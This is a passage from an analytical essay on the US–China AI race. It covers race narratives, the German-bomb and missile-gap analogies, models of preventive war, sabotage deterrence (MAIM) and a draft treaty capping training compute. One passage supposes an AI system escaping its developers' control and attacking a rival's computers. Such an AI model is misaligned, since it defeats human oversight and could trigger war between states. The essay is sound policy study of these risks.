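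Trump has spoken about the race more openly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, quotes him declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* notes that the administration often uses this framing to explain its push for more energy production and its limits on AI regulation. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", apparently meaning AI in general. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also said he would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it.

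Companies have spread the belief for longer than most politicians have. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how they have used it, and one of the four summarised the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed to American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and said his company would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned, on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would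 let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the proposals it sent the government for the AI plan.

Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for tighter controls on chip exports so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each policy would help the company that favours it, since Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors and Nvidia would have more customers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the combination of economic and security goals in talk of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms".

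This history shows that companies find the belief useful, but it does not show that the belief is false or that lobbying created government policy. Some of the officials behind the chip controls had worked in research on national security and existential risk, and seem to have sincerely feared Chinese AGI. The summary is not disinterested either, since Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder also supported two of the think tanks that, according to the summary, helped shape Biden's policy.

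The story of a race also came partly from China's own plans. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That ambition was real, but the plan was about AI in general, and the companies exaggerated it.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A country can compete for general technological advantage, meaning better factories, weapons and exports, without racing to superintelligence. This competition has no end point, and the country in second place still benefits and can catch up later. But if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, the race to build it ends there, and even a delay of a few months could look fatal.

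China almost certainly wants general advantage. American Affairs, a US policy journal, calls its desire for international AI leadership "beyond dispute", but adds that China measures success differently. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, finds that Chinese officials are focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this focus with an American obsession with AGI.

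Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung went further in October 2026, writing that only Washington appeared to be promoting the narrative of a race to superintelligence, and that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. Chinese policy documents partly support this view. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer also points out that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably need to do.

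There is also substantial evidence that China is pursuing AGI. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that China is pursuing AGI and practical applications at the same time, and that the state supports several approaches to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired systems and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. The Chinese government could therefore doubt the American approach and still be trying to build AGI.

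In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a route to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. The American Enterprise Institute cited this plan in arguing against a pause. The leaders of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. Companies' ambitions are different from state policy, and these Chinese companies invest much less than American labs. By early 2026 Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke count the ambitions of American companies as a race to AGI, and by the same standard Chinese companies are racing too.

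Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that general benchmarks consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. This small gap does not by itself show that China is aiming at superintelligence, because a country can stay that close by learning from published research and from its rivals' products. The gap matters more for the future, because it leaves the United States little time to react if China changes its aims.

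Chinese attitudes may already be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

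The claim that only Washington promotes the race to superintelligence is therefore too strong if it includes companies, but it remains plausible for governments. Even in Washington, many officials have a different race in mind. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then Trump's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China under certain conditions, which would be hard to explain if the government were racing for a decisive advantage.

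### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have made serious mistakes about their rivals before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that an extremely powerful uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin eight months earlier, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Many scientists joined the Allied project because they believed Hitler might get the bomb first.

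The German army began uranium research in 1939. By early 1942 it had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work shrank to a small reactor project that never achieved a sustained chain reaction. The Allies didn't know this and built up the Manhattan Project at enormous cost. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

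Allied fear of Germany also helped to start a race with the Soviet Union. American and British physicists had stopped publishing their work on fission to keep it from the Germans. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, suspected a secret bomb project and urged Stalin to begin one. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Allied work. The Soviet project started within a year and expanded greatly after Hiroshima.

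Khrushchev encouraged the mistaken American belief in a missile gap by boasting about Soviet missile production. American intelligence judged in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 within another year or two. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a build-up, gave higher estimates than the other services. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but was unwilling to reveal the secret reconnaissance that supported his doubts.

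In September 1961, satellite photographs led intelligence analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The American lead may also have helped create the threat that Americans had feared. Many historians think it was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, though Soviet leaders might have built many of them anyway.

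In both cases, correcting the mistake did not stop the programme. By then, the weapons served other purposes and had many supporters. If the same happened with AI, proof that China had not been racing might come too late to change American policy. The missile gap is also a reason to be cautious about Chinese executives' announcements of plans for superintelligence, since they may be trying to impress investors, much as Khrushchev was trying to impress Washington. But these two cases are famous partly because the fears proved false, so they cannot show how often such fears are wrong.

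### If the rival really is racing

A government can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949. Amodei argues that if democracies slow AI development by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. On this view, if the United States wrongly believed that China wasn't racing, it could lose its lead, and a government that had never agreed to any limits could control the most powerful AI.

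In the trust game, how much the United States loses from each mistake depends on whether China responds to American choices. The two-thirds threshold assumes that China does not respond, so the United States loses twice as much by holding back alone as by racing while China holds back. But if American racing leads China to race as well, the United States gets 2 instead of 4. The loss from either mistake is then the same, and the United States should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that China would do the same.

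The officials in the earlier example, who saw a 60% chance that China would hold back, would therefore race if they ignored their effect on China, but would hold back if they took it into account. This result depends on China seeing American restraint and responding before an advantage becomes permanent, and on how bad it would be for the United States to hold back alone. If that outcome were worth −2 instead of 0, the United States would again need two-thirds confidence.

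Even a real race would not prove that racing is the best choice. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people could be building AI very fast even if going fast is not in each one's own interest. Anyone who uses the race to justify imposing large risks on others, or to dismiss coordination as hopeless, needs to show that the incentives do favor going fast.

Official statements from Beijing are weak evidence about whether China is racing. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in a Chinese state magazine, Liang (2026) asks whether leading powers can compete and cooperate without seeking domination. A government racing in secret would have good reason to encourage such statements. China's spending on AI for factories and public services is also consistent with either racing or not racing.

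Some observations would be much better evidence of whether a state is racing to superintelligence. Such a state would probably direct scarce chips to a few projects, even at the expense of ordinary businesses. It might also move leading researchers into closed programmes and stop its best labs from releasing their models, as the Allied physicists stopped publishing. Chinese labs have continued to release powerful models for anyone to download, with their government's support. That counts against a national crash programme that includes those labs, but doesn't rule out a separate secret one.

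The timing of Chinese efforts is also evidence. If they grew mainly after new American restrictions, that would suggest China was reacting to them, especially if the extra money went into replacing the restricted goods. If they grew steadily whatever the United States did, that would suggest China had its own reasons to race. The best test would be a limited, visible American slowdown that the United States could reverse if China did not slow down too. American officials would learn little from it, however, unless they could see whether Chinese labs were slowing down.

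American officials would also need to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. On a visit to Washington, Qian found that several people wanted a larger lead over China before they would feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer.

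## Fear of losing, sabotage and war

An AI lead large enough to make the United States comfortable might convince China that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. China would then have a reason to act first, by sabotaging American AI projects or even going to war. The United States would have the same reason if China were ahead. Catastrophe could follow even if nobody lost control of an AI system or built superintelligence, because a government might attack merely because it expected its rival to build superintelligence and feared what the rival would do next.

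### Why promises may not prevent a war

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders might still fail to reach one, and found essentially two reasons. Each side may have private information about its own strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may find terms that suit them both but have no way to commit to keeping them. Fearon argued that this commitment problem explains preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

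Suppose that states A and B share something that yields 10 a year for ten years. A war now would give each a 50% chance of winning all of it and do 20 worth of damage to each side, so each would expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting. An even split is worth 50 to each, so both prefer it.

Now suppose that B will gain a decisive advantage after one year and could then take everything. Before then, B can hand over at most the first year's yield, which is 10. It can promise to keep sharing after that, but nothing would make it keep that promise once A was helpless. A expects 30 from fighting, so it attacks, although a lasting even split would have left both better off.

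A's decision depends on how it expects B to behave. If A expected B to leave it even 3 a year, waiting would be worth 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 and A would not attack. Nationalist talk of dominating rivals can therefore make a preventive attack more likely, even when the balance of power stays the same.

Whether A attacks also depends on how likely B is to gain the advantage. If B gains it and takes everything with probability q, and the even split otherwise continues, waiting is worth 10 + 45(1 − q) to A, so A attacks only if q is above 5/9, or about 56%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by Delaney, puts the chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50%. One reader who had investigated the question replied that it was below 10%. If A were certain that B alone would soon build superintelligence, an attack in this example could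 be justified on Delaney's estimate but not on the reader's.

Burdette and Demelash add in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the state must believe force is a cost-effective way to forestall its decline. If war cost A 40 in the example instead of 20, A would never gain by attacking. A nuclear war would cost far more, so a preventive war between the United States and China would be rational only if the attacker expected to avoid nuclear retaliation or thought defeat would be almost as bad.

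### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes several ways in which AI could lead states to misjudge these costs. AI capabilities can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and the tests researchers use to measure them are imprecise. Delaney points out that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not what is running inside it. Outsiders will know even less if companies keep their best models to themselves.

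Two rivals may therefore each believe that they are stronger. In the example, if A and B each thought they had an 80% chance of winning, each would expect 60 from a war, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a secret cyberattack could leave a state weaker than it realised when it entered a confrontation.

AI might also make nuclear deterrents look vulnerable. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Some analysts fear that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that intercepts every missile. Aschenbrenner has claimed that superintelligence could locate a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI, a legal research organisation, is unsure whether he is right and thinks nuclear arsenals might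 be quite resistant. But even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to launch in a crisis.

Leaders may also have less time to decide. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and could lead some states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of such decisions, but a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. An automated system might miss something a person would grasp, and an enemy might manipulate the system.

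Rendall and colleagues doubt whether any of this would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attacker might be unable to eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. One of Delaney's readers similarly expected superintelligence to look mostly like a benign commercial product. Rendall and colleagues think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

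### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. However good its AI was, the attacker could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

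The defender would also have many ways to respond, even without advanced AI of its own. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its movements at random. Against a near-perfect missile defence, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose modest nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny and the United States has thousands more warheads.

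If Fearon is right, a state with superintelligence could not safely conquer or fully dominate a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival would have much less reason to start a preventive war. Carnegie Endowment scholars Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that whether nuclear deterrence survives will therefore affect both the risks and the stakes of competition over AI. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would not have this protection.

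Fearon's argument gives more reason to doubt a planned first strike than one launched in panic. He accepts that restoring a weakened deterrent could itself be dangerous. Hidden warheads and missiles that nobody can contact after launch are obvious examples. He also thinks a first strike is more likely to come from mutual fear during a crisis than from calculation. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He advises whichever state is ahead to avoid overselling AI's military potential, advice that is hard to reconcile with official talk of global dominance.

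Timing also matters, because the countermeasures take time to build. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. But a faster race would give a worried state less time to protect its deterrent. The attacker would face delays too, since even a superintelligence would need factories to turn its designs into weapons.

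Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to doubt confident predictions, including Fearon's, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike would work. Even secure nuclear forces would not prevent every war. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

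### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A state that would never start a nuclear war might still sabotage its rival's AI projects. In the earlier example, suppose A sees a 60% chance that B will gain a decisive advantage, and sabotage would cut that chance to 30%. Sabotage would be worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 to A, and a cyberattack might cost very little.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this temptation could restrain both sides. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe a standoff, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower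 could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

The threat is against the rival's AI project, and it can escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project and might then secretly corrupt its training. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. For the threat to deter, each state must see enough of the other's work to tell ordinary AI development from a bid for dominance. Each must also know that the other is watching and could stop it.

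Unlike a promised pause, this arrangement does not require either state to trust the other's intentions. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. Suppose its rival would stop the project with probability s, leaving the racer with 1. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3s, so holding back is better if s is above 1/3. The more valuable leaders think superintelligence is, the more reliable the threat of sabotage has to be. If winning were worth 10 instead of 4, for example, s would have to be above 7/9.

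Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if each state can sabotage the other, both slow down. The state that is behind has less need to race if it can stop the leader, and the leader gains less from pressing ahead.

### Where the threat could fail

The first premise Delaney lists in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, ending Communist Party rule or China's status as a great power. If Chinese leaders do not expect this, they have little reason to risk sabotage, and the United States has little reason to fear it. Mueller suggests that they might even be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

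Each state must also know what would provoke an attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence requires clear red lines that rivals can monitor and have communicated to each other. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. A ban on AI that helps build better AI would be too broad, since AI already writes much of the code used in AI research. Mueller adds that a precise red line can encourage a rival to go right up to it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings about which projects would count as destabilising. These would reduce the uncertainty, but the rivals would have to negotiate them.

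Detection is a further difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. Few companies would aim for that level, and it would be hard to maintain. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would then depend on threats to launch missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

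Even successful sabotage may be hard to interpret, because engineers may not know whether an enemy or their own mistake caused a training run to fail. If the state blames a mistake, it will start again, and the attack will have delayed the project without deterring the state. The state may also mistake its own error for sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Dispersed computing would also make sabotage harder. One huge training run in one place is a fairly easy target, but Mueller doubts that a few limited strikes could cripple the American AI sector, which is large, partly duplicated and spread across several companies. Better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying data centres deep underground would be impractical, and that inspections could replace sabotage once computing becomes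 too dispersed to attack. But the point about burial doesn't address dispersal, and inspections depend on states agreeing to let inspectors in.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. But if one side's defences against cyberattacks improved, the other would have to either bomb data centres or give up the threat of sabotage. Retaliation in kind might also fail to deter the country that is behind. If both countries lost their AI projects, that country would have lost less, so Mueller thinks the leader might have to threaten greater harm. Each such threat would bring the two sides closer to a general war.

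A state could judge this risk worth taking. In the example, sabotage was worth 13.5 to A. If A would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of everything at stake, a 1% chance of starting one would mean an expected loss of 10, and A would go ahead if the sabotage itself took few resources. At 2%, the expected loss would be 20 and A would hold back. Repeated sabotage, with a 1% risk each time, would soon become very dangerous.

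### What deterrence needs from both sides

States can sabotage a rival without any agreement, and this ability may already make leaders more cautious. For deterrence to be stable, each state must also know the other's red lines and be able to show that it has not crossed them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their missile defences, in a 1972 treaty that kept each side vulnerable to retaliation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and according to Fearon, this seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

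The equivalent for AI would be an agreement to leave large projects open to inspection or interruption. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest both inspections and joint off-switches. These measures would require less trust than a pause based on promises, since each state would keep some ability to stop a rival that cheated. But they would still require officials who talk to each other and governments willing to accept limits. An insular government could therefore keep threatening sabotage while refusing the contacts that make the threat safer.

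Deterrence also postpones the commitment problem without solving it, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last. A lasting solution would have to change what a state expects to happen if its rival wins. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* recommends commitments to share the power that AI brings, which would reduce the incentive to start a war. Delaney suggests building AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Rivals would have good reason to accept such an AI only if they could check that it would refuse.

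## What an agreement between rivals would contain and how it would be checked

States have far more experience of counting each other's missiles than of checking how an AI system will behave. Most proposals for an AI agreement therefore concern things that inspectors could count or watch, such as chips, data centres and training runs. Proposals range from an emergency telephone line to a worldwide halt, and the more a state gives up under an agreement, the more it needs to know about what its rival is doing.

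### From hotlines to a halt

The least demanding proposal is that rivals warn each other of accidents. If an American AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese computers, officials in Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, so this kind of agreement mainly reduces the risk that rivalry leads to war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States and China might start here and gradually do more. Their leaders would first promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later they would set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and give notice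 of large training runs.

A state that distrusts its rival can still accept a hotline, because it gives up almost nothing by answering a call. It may hesitate to report its own accidents, since each report reveals a weakness. It may also doubt the rival's explanations, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

Shared safety research and common testing standards affect how careful developers are. Each state would suffer if its rival lost control of a powerful system, so each has a selfish reason to help the other avoid that. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that the United States work with China on standards for testing whether openly released models could help people make biological weapons. A state might refuse to cooperate because tests reveal what its models can do, or because some safety methods also make AI more capable. Cooperation also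 might not lower the total risk, since a small improvement in safety can encourage riskier use.

Limits on training slow AI development. They constrain the leader more than the laggard, because a common limit stops the leader first and lets the laggard catch up. If the limit is below the leader's current level, the leader may have to give up some of its advantage. Arms treaties have required such sacrifices before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The laggard has more reason to accept a limit, but it may suspect that the leader has already secretly exceeded it.

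A joint international project would reduce the number of competing teams and the hostility between them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, combines such a project with a limit on computing power. An international agency would enforce the limit and study how to control highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the limit if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, so it would be assessing the safety of its own work.

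The leading country might refuse to join a joint project because it would be teaching its rival. Either side could withdraw its experts and use what they had learned in a national project. Before starting, the members would have to agree on who would control the finished system, and they are rivals largely because they disagree about that.

A full halt acts on every link, because if nobody builds a superintelligence, nobody can lose control of it or fight over it. It also requires the most confidence in the other side, because neither state wants to halt alone.

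### A bargain between leader and laggard

Under a less drastic arrangement, only the laggard would stop. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others in return. They take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and gained help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help and inspects those countries' nuclear sites.

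In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in AI, and the leader starts G discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can do research at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ, and an accident costs each state λ. A discovery that only one state has is worth α to it in every period, and a discovery that both have is worth α/2 to each. Each new discovery by the most advanced state has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period and the loser loses κ.

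Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays at G. If either state breaks the deal, both return to what they would have done without it. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Both also gain because only one state is now causing accidents, which halves the expected loss from them compared with a race.

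Whether both states accept depends on the gap. Stafford and Trager give an example with ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1, κ = 4 and an expected accident cost of 0.25 for each period of research:

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

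In this example, a deal in which the laggard gives up and the leader shares works only at a gap of 2, though other values allow a wider range. At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking to give up, and at a gap of 3, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it has little reason to share.

The value of ordinary advances (α) determines which pattern applies. If α is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a bargain. If α is in a middle range and the stakes are high, a bargain works only when the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. If α is very high, the two states will not both accept a bargain, whatever the gap.

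Higher stakes can help rivals reach an agreement. If the loss from defeat were 1 instead of 4 in the example, the laggard would stop whatever the size of the gap, but the leader would never share because it would have too little to fear from a race.

For AI, this suggests that widening the American lead could remove America's reason to bargain. China would still want the technology, but the United States would see less need to offer it. Nobody can say whether the present gap is in the right range, because the gap in the model is measured in discoveries, and real research can't be measured that way. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement might require the leader to share all its research up to a certain date.

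The leader might prefer to pay the laggard to stop research, but such a deal can unravel because the gap grows while the laggard is idle. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume research before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying sooner, and repeating this reasoning leads both to reject the deal from the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can work where payment fails if ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off.

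The bargain can sometimes hold even when one side could cheat undetected. In one extension of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research in secret. The laggard may still comply if transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are so harmful or likely that secret research isn't worth the risk. In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This works for some parameter values, but the deal may collapse through bad luck if the leader makes no progress and has nothing left to share.

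The nuclear precedent gives the idea some support. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Countries close to a bomb insisted on access to civilian technology before they would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which matches the model. Stafford and Trager acknowledge some studies showing that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Many countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which may have reduced their need for weapons of their own.

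China would have no such protection if the United States built superintelligence first. It would have to accept certain defeat in exchange for older technology, and hope that the victor treated it well. That might be tolerable if transformative AI brought only a large economic advantage, but much less so if it brought a decisive advantage. The model also leaves out the danger that transformative AI itself escapes control, because the only accidents it includes come from the research leading to that technology. The bargain would reduce the number of racers without making the winner's AI safe. Stafford and Trager allow that, for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on research in some areas might be better.

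### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty of fifteen articles that sets out such a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and believe that AI companies will not learn to control superintelligence before they build it. The halt might have to last for decades. They accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and offer the draft as a goal.

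The main limits concern training, in which a developer adjusts an AI model by running it on huge amounts of data. The draft measures the scale of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list.
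- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

These limits are strict enough to ban training new models as large as some that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using the old models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

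The draft also requires owners to keep any large group of AI chips in a declared and monitored site. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. These chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Limits on chips would not be enough for long, because researchers have been reducing the computing needed to train equally capable models by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the cut-off would have to drop from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, and to less than one after three. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. It allows work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

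Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and these are probably the part of the draft that would meet the most domestic resistance. They would make some ordinary computer science illegal and would be hard to enforce evenly. About 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, so inspectors could interview many of them and place auditors in their laboratories, but a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

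An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would run the treaty, and either country could veto any decision. This control would give the two strongest powers a reason to join, but other countries might object because the council could amend the treaty without their consent. Those countries would gain access to AI chips by joining, since members could not sell chips to outsiders without special permission. A technical body would oversee the inspections. It could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

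The draft has to cover everyone because a halt by a few would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special problem because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan could follow the treaty without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites.

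If a state or company broke the rules, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the treaty's conditions. Few governments would believe that a nuclear power would keep this promise if a rival bombed its territory. The threat of force is more credible against weaker countries. The United States and China would each probably rely more on their ability to resume their own AI programmes.

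A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. A government that wanted to race would have a strong reason to ignore this requirement. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, or keeping important equipment in third countries. A nationalist government might find these hard to accept, since a foreign rival could turn off machines its economy depends on.

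### Checking compliance, step by step

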